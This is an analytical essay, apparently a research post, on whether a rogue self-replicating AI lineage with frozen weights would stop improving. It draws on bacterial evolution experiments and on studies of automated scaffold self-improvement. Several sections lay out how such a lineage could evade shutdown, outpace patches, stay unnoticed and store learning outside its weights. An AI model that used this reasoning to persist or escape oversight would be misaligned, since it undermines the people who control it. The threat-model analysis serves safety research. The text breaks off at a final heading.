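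Agents would probably suffer less from clonal interference. An agent that writes a useful tool can send the file to other agents, which can add it to their existing improvements. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that such agents, unlike organisms, have no sharp boundaries between species and can split and combine freely.

Diminishing returns seem more likely to carry over. Suppose an agent fails on 20 tasks out of 100. A new checking script that catches half of its failures would gain it 10 tasks. If earlier improvements had already reduced the failures to 4, the same script would gain it only 2. However, some scaffold changes, such as better testing tools, can make later changes more valuable.

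Trying more variants may not speed up adaptation much. In three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested, the mutation rate had risen about 100-fold. These three were the fittest throughout, but Lenski describes their improvement as only slightly faster. Most random mutations are useless or harmful, so a higher mutation rate also produces more harmful ones. Agents that choose their changes deliberately might do better.

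### A constant environment and a fixed part

The comparison between bacteria and fixed-weight agents treats two different restrictions as one. Lenski's bacteria had a constant environment but could change any part of their genome, whereas fixed weights keep part of an agent constant but not its environment.

| | Everything heritable can change | Part of what matters is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant environment** | Lenski's bacteria | An agent rewriting its scaffold to do better on a fixed set of tests |
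| **Changing environment** | Bacteria in nature | A fixed-weight rogue lineage |

A rogue lineage with fixed weights therefore differs from the bacteria in both respects. Selection can't act on its weights, which hold most of its abilities, and this suggests that it would have less room to improve than the bacteria had. Its conditions also change, which suggests that it would have more to adapt to. The experiment can't show how much a lineage loses when its weights are fixed, or what happens when conditions change.

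One event in the experiment shows why it matters which parts can change. The medium has always contained citrate, which the researchers include for chemical reasons but which could in principle serve as food. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to help identify the species. Around generation 31,000, one population began to grow on citrate. None of the other eleven had done so by generation 66,000, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

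The environment had not changed, and citrate had been present from the start. A DNA rearrangement joined the gene for a transport protein to a new genetic switch, and the population needed several other mutations before it could grow on citrate efficiently. If that part of the genome had been unable to change, the population could not have evolved this way of using citrate, however long selection went on. Fixed weights could similarly prevent a rogue AI lineage from gaining some abilities.

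Even the location of a fitness peak depends on which kinds of mutations are allowed. Banse, Elena and Beslon (2024), in *Innovation in viruses*, studied this with simulated virus-like organisms whose genomes contained a few hundred letters. These genomes could mutate one letter at a time, gain or lose short stretches, or undergo larger rearrangements, such as duplicating a segment.

The researchers followed the usual convention and counted a genome as being on a peak if no change to a single letter would improve it. In a constant environment, they identified the mutation that led away from a peak in 619 cases. In 383 of these, the mutation was harmful, so the population had to get worse before it got better. In another 175, the mutation was beneficial, but it was an insertion, a deletion or a rearrangement, so the genome had been on a peak only if such mutations are ignored.

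There are also far more possible large changes than small ones. Banse and colleagues calculate that a genome of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes but 999 million possible duplications. Most duplications are harmful, and only 261 became permanent across 900 simulated populations. But when a duplication led a population away from a peak, the gain was almost ten times as large as when another kind of mutation did. A duplication leaves the original segment in place and adds new material that later mutations can modify.

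An agent can do something similar by copying a working tool and altering the copy. An agent that can only reword its prompt could get stuck at a point where one that writes new programs would keep improving. To tell whether a lineage with fixed weights is near a peak, one therefore also has to know what kinds of changes it can make to its scaffold.

### What happens when the environment changes

In their main experiment, Banse and colleagues compared constant and changing environments. They first let 30 populations of 4,096 simulated viruses adapt to one environment for 200,000 generations. They then made 30 copies of each population and kept these 900 copies in the same environment. They put another 900 copies in a slightly changed environment, which immediately lowered their fitness. They analysed the next 25,000 generations of both groups.

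In the constant environment, a flat line best described 505 of the 900 runs, and the median gain in fitness was 0.00002. After the change, none of the 900 runs was flat, and the median gain was 0.053. Almost all populations in the changed environment began to adapt immediately, while those that improved in the constant environment began at apparently random times.

This supports the idea that well-adapted populations tend to stop improving until conditions change. It doesn't support a strict rule, because 87 of the runs in the constant environment gained more fitness than the least successful run after the change. The renewed improvement also tended to fade. Of the three simple curves tested, a hyperbola, which has an upper limit, fit best for 592 of the 900 runs in the changed environment. When the researchers allowed several hyperbolas in succession, they found that many runs consisted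 of bursts of improvement separated by long periods without progress. A plateau in such a population may therefore not be its limit.

Real bacteria respond to change in much the same way. Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026), in *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, took bacteria from five of Lenski's populations after 50,000 generations, along with their ancestor. They let some descendants evolve in the old medium, where glucose was scarce, and others in a new medium, where nitrogen was. After 1,000 generations, the bacteria in the new medium were 56% fitter there than their founders. Lenski's populations had needed at least 20,000 generations for a similar gain in the old medium.

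In the old medium, by contrast, the bacteria that had already evolved for 50,000 generations gained only about 0.03 on average, which was not statistically significant, while those founded from the ancestor gained 0.27. For the long-adapted bacteria, the power law predicts a gain of only about 0.2% in 1,000 generations, far too little for competitions on this scale to detect.

### The environment of a rogue lineage

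People would try to get rid of a rogue lineage. Hosting companies could shut down its servers, model providers could block requests that seemed to come from its agents, financial firms could cut off its money, and security specialists could exploit flaws in its software. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses these methods and predicts an arms race, in which each side's changes alter the problem the other has to solve.

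Software changes too, whether or not anyone is fighting a particular lineage. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) points out that security teams use the same new security advisories that helped Guan and colleagues' worm break into machines. Each advisory can give a lineage a new way into some machines and prompt their owners to close it.

The pressures a lineage faces depend on how it is built. The worm does not need any commercial AI platform, according to the researchers' website, CleverHans, so no model provider could stop it by refusing service. Patches could still keep it out of machines.

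Other lineages would also be part of the environment. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expects that once conditions can support a few such agents, they will quickly multiply to fill all the available space, including nearby niches. Agents would then compete for the same machines and money, and an agent's share could shrink just because its rivals had improved. New AI models would have a similar effect, since defenders and rivals could use them while a fixed-weight lineage could not.

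Even so, parts of this environment might hardly change for long periods. Some machines go unpatched for years. An agent that does no visible harm may look like any other program running in the cloud, so nobody may try to remove it. Whether the lineage plateaus depends on how quickly conditions change compared with how quickly it adapts. If it can try a hundred new scaffolds between two changes in the defences, it may reach a plateau each time, like the simulated viruses that improved in a burst and then stopped improving.

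Lenski and colleagues suggest that core functions such as metabolism may face constant demands even in organisms whose surroundings vary. For an agent, the equivalents might be planning long jobs, finding errors in code and recovering from failed commands, which it would have to do whatever defences it faced. Its gains in these general skills could shrink over time, as the bacteria's fitness gains did, while its methods for getting past particular defences kept changing.

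The environment as a whole is therefore unlikely to stay constant for long, which weakens any argument that a rogue lineage must stop adapting because it has nothing new to adapt to. A changing environment does not refute the separate argument from fixed weights, because a new problem, such as a security patch, does not improve the model the agents use to solve it.

### Renewed fitness without new capability

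A lineage that starts adapting again after its environment changes may only be recovering the fitness it lost. In the simulated viruses, the change lowered fitness by a median of 0.041, and the median gain afterwards was 0.053, so roughly three quarters of the typical gain made up for the loss.

The same could happen to a rogue lineage. Suppose it gets into 40 of every 100 machines it tries, until a patch closes its usual way in and it gets into only 10. It then finds another flaw that is about as hard to exploit, and gets into 38. An observer who began counting just after the patch would see its success rate rise almost fourfold, even though it can't do anything harder than before. Biologists call this kind of situation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

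Lenski's bacteria, like Hintze's replicators, got worse at something that selection did not reward. Their medium contained no antibiotics, and Donofrio and colleagues summarise earlier studies which found that the bacteria had typically become more vulnerable to antibiotics than their ancestor. The largest changes came in the first 2,000 generations, when fitness was also rising fastest.

A type that wins now is not necessarily fitter than those replaced long ago. Lenski recalls an experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which one type of yeast displaced another, and a third then displaced the second, but the original type could beat the third. Fitness declined over the long run even though selection favoured every replacement. Lenski's own bacteria show no sign of this. In hundreds of competitions between samples from one population, researchers found no significant exceptions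 to the rule that if a second type beats the first and a third beats the second, the third also beats the first. But in an arms race between agents and defenders, agents could abandon a method when defenders learned to block it and use it again once defenders had stopped looking for it.

But competition against changing rivals can also produce more capable programs, even when the model writing them never changes. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The model's weights stayed fixed, and selection kept the successful programs.

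The researchers first evolved programs separately against each of 294 unchanging programs written by people. For 96.3% of these human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the winners were specialists, and on average each could beat or draw with only 27.9% of the human programs.

The researchers then changed the opposition each round, so that the model had to evolve a program that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 series of such rounds, the new programs became better on average against human-written programs. This is evidence of greater capability as well as fitness, because the human-written programs were a fixed test that played no part in selection. One evolved program beat or drew with about 85% of them.

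Some of the apparent progress against rivals was circular. When each new program had to beat only the previous winner, the researchers often found three programs that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. These cycles were 77% less common when each new program faced all of the earlier winners. A lineage that must keep working against many old and new defences at once may therefore gain more general skill than one that only needs to get past the latest.

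Here too the changes became smaller over time. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to the design, in which each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing collection. The game is far simpler than the world a rogue agent would face, and the model evolved small programs rather than its own scaffold. But in preliminary trials larger models did not do significantly better, which suggests the weights were not the main limit on how well these programs could play.

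## What changing the scaffold alone has added to fixed models

The ceiling argument's fourth premise is that well-built scaffolds already get nearly everything they can out of a model. If so, neither swapping one good scaffold for another nor searching at length for a better one should change performance much. Researchers have tried both with the model's weights fixed.

### Scaffolds built by people

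Claude Code and Codex are programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, have tuned to their own models. In February 2026 METR tested whether these scaffolds beat the two general-purpose ones it uses for evaluations, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several subagents suggest possible actions, others rate them, and only the top-rated action is carried out. METR compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time.

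The commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage. METR resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) barely changed its result. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests leave the agent to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering more help, even though there was no user to reply.

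Public leaderboards suggest much larger effects. Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to scores cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The six leading models in SEAL were within 4.9 percentage points of each other, so changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference as choosing among those models. On another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one.

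*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) is a controlled comparison of two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Switching between any two scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

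Such savings count as gains in capability. If one scaffold solves a task for $4 and another does it for 10 cents, $100 pays for 25 solutions with the first and 1,000 with the second. A rogue lineage that had to pay for its own computing could gain a lot from a cheaper scaffold, even if that scaffold solved no new kinds of task.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gap in a controlled comparison. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two more structured scaffolds, one of which made the model write a plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's score changed by only about 6 points. Before the experiment, Starace predicted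 that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on these tasks Opus depended on its scaffold more than the two weaker Claude models.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement is noise, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, and most comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the effect of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check each repair.

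On the 45 hardest tasks, a switch of scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. So did a rerun. The numbers of tasks solved by three of the models show how much more the model mattered than the scaffold (each number is one run):

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
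| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |

Liu and Han also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 easier tasks. In 8 of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and Claude Code has many more features. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold did not significantly raise a fixed model's score but nearly doubled the tokens it used.

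Small experiments can miss moderate effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 12 points only half the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so they could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

Some large differences are real but come from a particular fault. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on the larger set in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because some of its replies hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue them. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Starace's result has a similar weakness. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools and not from how the scaffolds organise the work.

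Internet access can also distort scores. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, the agents downloaded the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access.

A scaffold can also matter a great deal when a long job fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, with old search results and test logs. Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one scaffold in *Same Model, Different Harness*. The plain version kept the whole history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results once the window was half full, left the newest four intact, and prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command.

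Lewis gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same 169 programming tasks with three sizes of window:

| Window (tokens) | Solved with the plain version | Solved with the other version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, the better scaffold recovered about half of the tasks that the plain one lost because the window was too small, but it made no difference in the largest. Without any retuning, it also helped three other models in the small window, raising Devstral from 22 solved tasks to 53. Part of the gain came from making about twice as many calls to Qwen3.6, often on tasks where the plain scaffold had already stopped. A rogue lineage running on cheap machines with little memory might have to use small windows, so this kind of improvement could help it more than it helps a company with large servers.

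Differences like these may explain why Claude Code added nothing to Opus 4.5 in METR's test but 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. METR's baseline was ReAct, and the leaderboard's baseline was SEAL. The tasks also differed, and the two SWE-bench Pro scores come from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment. They are good evidence that the choice of scaffold can affect a published score, but weak evidence about how close Claude Code is to the ceiling.

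Replacing a poor or unsuitable scaffold can add a lot, but replacing one good scaffold with another usually adds a few points at most. This is consistent with premise 4 but doesn't establish it, because most of these scaffolds use the same basic loop and their developers could all have missed the same improvement.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

An automated search might find what those developers missed. It is also closer to what a rogue lineage would do, because each new scaffold can build on earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one deliberately simple agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

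1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

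The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used to test it, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Changes to its scaffold included more precise file editing and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, and raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. That run is less like a fixed-weight lineage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the scaffolds while a different model, o3-mini, did the tasks.

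In the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, agents scored below their parents at rounds 4 and 56 before later agents beat all of their predecessors. The archive made this recovery possible by keeping agents that were not yet the best. The program reached only 39.7% when it always built on the highest scorer, and 23.0% when it kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent. A rogue lineage would lose its less successful variants unless its agents saved old versions, so it might get stuck more easily.

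Some of the gain also came from improvements in the agents doing the rewriting. When the original agent made all the changes, gains tapered off early and the best score was 39.0%.

The SWE-bench scaffold improved other models' scores, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot barely helped the two Claude models, raising one from 32.0% to 33.3% and the other from 35.6% to 36.8%. Both had scored higher with the simple starting scaffold than o3-mini did after 80 rounds of improvement.

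Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the human-written instructions for analysing an agent's failures and choosing what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its agents contain both the code that does a task and the code that produces new agents, and can rewrite either. The methods for choosing parent agents and for scoring stay fixed.

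After 80 rounds on Polyglot, this system's score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a result similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It was more useful outside programming. On a task that involves predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, the score rose from 0 to 71.0% in 100 rounds, while a hand-built scaffold scored 63.0%. But the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would often have been correct, so the rise greatly overstates how much the agents' judgement improved.

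The agents learned something general about how to improve. They built a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. When the researchers moved agents from earlier tasks to grading olympiad mathematics, the agents' improvement code raised the score from 0 to 63.0% in 50 rounds. The original improvement code made no progress in the same number of rounds.

This head start mostly disappeared over a longer search. After 200 rounds in which agents could keep changing their improvement code, those with earlier experience scored 64.0% and those without it scored 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience made these agents improve faster but did not clearly raise their final score. The experienced agents' score was also close to the 63.0% reached in 50 rounds, which suggests a plateau, although the two experiments had slightly different designs.

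*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) keeps even more of its history, letting a coding agent read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold. The agent works out what went wrong and writes one or more new scaffolds. The system tests them, saves the results and repeats the process. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read the logs and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores.

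In that experiment the final scaffold scored 48.6% on new examples, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-built one, and put less than a quarter as much text into the context window. Most of the gain came from a single dataset on predicting criminal charges, and the new scaffold did slightly worse on a chemistry dataset. The search needed only its first four trials to match the final accuracy that the next-best automated method reached after 60.

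A scaffold that Meta-Harness developed for olympiad mathematics also transferred to other models. It looks up similar solved problems. Lee and colleagues selected it for its results with one small model, then tested it with that model and four others. It improved all five, by an average of 4.7 points over no lookup. An ordinary keyword search scored only 1.3 points lower, so most of the gain came from looking up examples at all.

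### Weak and strong starting points

The size of these gains depends heavily on the scaffold that the search starts from:

| System and task | Starting scaffold | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Two basic tools | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Two basic tools | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents, predicting paper acceptance | One call to the model | 0% | 71.0% |
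| Hyperagents, grading mathematics | A good hand-built grader | 56.1% | 60.1% |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 | Good hand-built scaffolds | 74.7% | 76.4% |

The searches that started with almost no scaffold gained a lot, but human engineers had already achieved much of the same improvement. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had confirmed, and worse than the best commercial agents.

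The searches that started from a good scaffold gained only a few points. The Terminal-Bench 2 result is especially relevant because Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the scaffolds and did the tasks, as a single model would in a fixed-weight lineage. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 1.7-point gain is about one and a half tasks. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which an unchanged agent's score on a larger benchmark varied by 2 to 6 points between reruns. Meta-Harness also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, which favours the new scaffold.

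Larger gains on this benchmark do exist. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite another automated search that raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

Premise 4 therefore looks roughly right for programming benchmarks where many teams compete. It looks weaker where fewer people have worked on scaffolds, such as in classifying criminal charges, where Meta-Harness scored 45% and the best hand-built scaffold scored 29%. Scaffolds may also have had less work for some skills a rogue lineage would need, such as earning money without an owner or keeping many copies running on unreliable machines. The searches also lasted only 20 to 200 rounds, so any limit they suggest may not hold in longer searches. Early data from Lenski's bacteria also suggested a limit, which later generations passed.

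### An agent revising its own work

The frozen-weight theorem predicts that gains eventually shrink on any score with a maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for this in an experiment where the agent could revise its answer to a task but not its scaffold. They used 55 real software problems and allowed the agent a first attempt and up to three revisions on each. They tested Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 with three kinds of feedback, and ran each combination of problem, model and feedback five times, for 1,650 runs.

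After each round they ran the software's tests and recorded the share that passed. The average gain in each task's best score so far was:

| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Each of Sonnet's revisions added a little less than half as much as the one before, while Haiku's gains hardly fell between the second and third revisions. At most 2.9% of rounds made the result worse, but many changed nothing. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule one out. The choice of model mattered far more, with Sonnet passing every test on 71–75% of tasks and Haiku on 29–38%.

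The decline in gains has two confounds. One is that the average includes tasks the agent has already solved, on which it can't improve further. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each unsolved task in each round, then out of 100 tasks it will solve about 40 in the first round, 24 in the second and 14 in the third. Its gains shrink even though it is just as good at unsolved tasks as before. In practice the remaining tasks are also harder, which makes the gains shrink faster.

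The other confound is that the agent stopped as soon as it passed a task. Later rounds therefore covered only tasks it had not yet passed, and the number of Sonnet's cases that could still improve fell from 113 at the first revision to 49 at the third. For these reasons, the gains would have shrunk somewhat even if the weights set no ceiling.

Human programmers also slow down as a session goes on. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues counted the lines of code changed in each batch of work that programmers saved during 401 AI-assisted sessions at a software company. In a typical session, each batch was about 77% as large as the one before. In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, the figure was 86%. Programmers usually make the big changes first and then polish, so a session can slow down even when the programmer is not near the limit of their ability.

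### More reliable or able to do more

The proposed experiment would compare four scaffolds, ranging from no tools to tools that the agent writes itself. It would avoid both confounds by using a fixed set of tasks and running every round, even after the agent had passed. If gains fell as they did in the human sessions, regardless of the agent's tools, the ordinary course of editing would be enough to explain the slowdown.

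Nobody had run the full ladder when it was proposed, but Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar comparison, two scaffolds at a time, in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. They used Meta-Harness to improve a scaffold, then gave a fixed model many attempts at each task with the old and new versions. The old scaffold should catch up after enough attempts if the new one only makes the model more reliable, but a gap should remain if the new one lets the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

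In predicting criminal charges, the new scaffold mostly made the model more reliable. It raised the success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points. But over 64 attempts, the model solved 56 of the 100 tasks at least once with the new scaffold, compared with 53 with the old one. The model solved seven tasks only with the new scaffold and four only with the old one. A lineage with a verifier could have got most of these successes from the old scaffold by trying repeatedly, though this would have taken more compute. A lineage without a verifier would benefit much more from the new scaffold, because it couldn't tell which of its attempts were right.

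Changing the scaffold sometimes let a model solve new tasks when it could look things up or act on its surroundings. One question required finding two documents in turn, the second of them about the film producer George Litto. With the old scaffold, the second search repeated the original question, and the model never found that document in 128 attempts. With the new one, the second search used the name found in the first, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. In a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, the model solved 83% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts with the old scaffold, and 89% and 92% with two improved ones. It also reached 92% with the old scaffold when it reasoned for longer.

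Better scaffolds added little on hard questions that require several documents. An 8-billion-parameter model could answer 71% of these questions within 128 attempts in the old scaffold, and 71–73% in the improved ones. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 78% in the old scaffold. Kim and colleagues also tested the smaller model in all 40 scaffolds that one search had produced for it, and it didn't match the larger model on the hard questions in any of them.

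## Learning that is stored outside the weights

Premise 2 of the ceiling argument is that no scaffold within reach can take a given set of weights beyond some finite capability. The most serious objection is that a lineage can keep learning while its model stays frozen, because it can store what it learns outside the weights. It can write notes, train small models to use as tools, devote more computing time to each task, or learn from other agents.

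### Notes, memory files and saved tools

The simplest way for an agent to learn is to write notes that its control code puts into later prompts. Copies of the agent inherit these notes, which can include facts discovered after the model was trained. Guan and colleagues' worm relied on outside text of this kind when it exploited flaws published after its model's training data ended.

Guan and colleagues explain the worm's success by distinguishing the information a model has, which comes from its weights and its context, from its ability to reason and decide. They suspect that small models did badly in earlier hacking tests mainly because their weights hold fewer facts. A small model may correctly infer that a web server has a certain weakness but lack the exact text that would exploit it. A scaffold can look the text up, which may also prompt the model to use related information from its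 training. If this is right, notes can make up for missing knowledge much more easily than for poor reasoning.

Saved tools can reduce the amount of reasoning a task needs. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, so it completes the job only 36% of the time. After one successful run, it saves the 20 steps as a program. Later copies only have to pick the right program and start it, which they might manage 95% of the time, even though the model is no better at the individual steps.

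A lineage's notes can grow without limit, but its model can only read one context window at a time. If the lineage has 200 million tokens of notes and the model has a window of 200,000 tokens, the agent has to choose the relevant thousandth of the notes before reading them.

Filling the context window with notes can also make a model's answers worse. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that with a long enough prompt, a transformer that answers one question correctly is almost as likely to give that same answer to any other question of the same length that ends in the same token. The prompt then affects the answer far more than the question does. The proof doesn't give the prompt length at which this would happen in a particular commercial model.

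The same paper shows that a prompt that works on a set of examples can be relied on to work on new ones only if there are enough examples for the prompt's length. An agent that writes ten pages of lessons after three failures may mostly be recording details peculiar to those cases, and its copies will inherit the bad advice along with the good.

### Tools that contain trained models

A saved tool can be the product of training. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which an agent reads a summary of a Chinese criminal case and picks the charge from 191 possibilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the agent's scaffold to rely on a text classifier. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% before any change to the agent's language model, gpt-oss-120b.

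The classifier uses two standard methods that predate the era of language models. TF-IDF turns each case into a list of numbers based on how often short runs of characters occur in it, giving more weight to runs that are rare in other cases. A linear support vector classifier then learns from cases with known charges how strongly each run counts for or against each charge. The benchmark supplies 5,332 cases for training.

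Hebbar and colleagues describe the scaffold changes as improvements in software engineering, and say that giving a model knowledge of a subject takes weight updates. The classifier doesn't fit this division well. It learned from legal cases and stores the result as numbers, as a language model does. These numbers are weights in the ordinary sense, although they belong to the scaffold. If the classifier used 100,000 different character sequences, it would have 191 × 100,000, or about 19 million, weights.

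Such an agent still has fixed weights by the definition used so far, because its language model hasn't changed. But the label "fixed weights" is a poor guide to how much the agent can learn. A lineage could train separate classifiers for many tasks, such as spotting promising jobs or predicting which servers will stay online, and pass them all to its copies. The bound in the frozen-weight theorem still holds, since it covers any scaffold the model can construct, but with these tools it depends less on the frozen weights.

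The label "fixed-weight" stops being useful if the trained tool takes over the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent asks a second language model what to do next and always follows the answer. The frozen model then does little more than pass messages, and the lineage has in effect switched models. It therefore makes sense to call a lineage fixed-weight only if the model that chooses the agent's actions keeps the same weights.

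Small tools take little compute to train. An ordinary laptop can train a linear classifier on a few thousand texts. But each tool is narrow. A classifier of criminal charges can't plan a journey or repair a program, and each new tool needs its own examples with known answers. A lineage can collect these easily when it soon learns how its attempts turned out, but would find them much harder to get for rare events or for plans that take months.

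### More computation per task

A frozen model can also do more if it works for longer. For example, a transformer that must answer at once can't reliably tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, according to earlier work cited in *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). If the model can write out intermediate steps, its output serves as working memory, and it only has to note after each digit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even.

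Another way to spend computing time is to try the same task repeatedly. Coverage is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give 40% coverage and a hundred give 99%. This calculation overestimates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty. The table compares a set in which every task has a 5% chance per attempt with one in which half the tasks have a 10% chance and the other half have none. In both sets, a single attempt solves 5% of tasks on average.

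| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

Repetition can't help with tasks the agent has no chance of solving, and it helps very little if the chance is tiny. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

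Coverage is useful only with a verifier. Without one, an agent may produce a correct answer among a hundred and be unable to pick it out. A majority vote is a poor substitute when copies of one model fail together. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents on 55 tasks. More than half of the agents failed on each of 23 tasks, so a majority vote would have got 42% wrong, while the average agent working alone got 36% wrong. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that voting helped.

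Weighting the votes doesn't remove the problem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues analyse boosting, which gives extra weight in each round to the tasks the group still gets wrong. The method keeps working only if each round's agent gets at least a share ½ + γ of the tasks right, counted by weight. If even the best weighted vote gets a share ε₀ of the tasks wrong, the method can keep working for at most ln(1/ε₀) / (2γ²) rounds. With 55 tasks, one of which no weighted vote can get right, and γ = 0.1, the limit is 200 rounds, however much computing time the group has.

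An imperfect verifier causes the most trouble on hard tasks. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and also 1% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 5% of the time, about 84% of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right only once in a thousand attempts, about 9% of them are correct, and running the test more often doesn't raise that share.

A rogue lineage would have good ways to check some of its work, such as whether a program runs or a payment arrives. It would often lack good ways to check its decisions about whom to trust or how to stay unnoticed. A mistake in those decisions might also alert somebody and rule out a second attempt.

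An agent learns from extra computation only if it keeps the result. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The first success will cost about $2,000 on average. If the agent saves a working solution, every copy can reuse it for almost nothing. By searching for solutions and saving them, a lineage can raise its success rate on familiar problems from near zero to near certainty, though a new problem may require another $2,000 search.

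### Knowledge shared across a population

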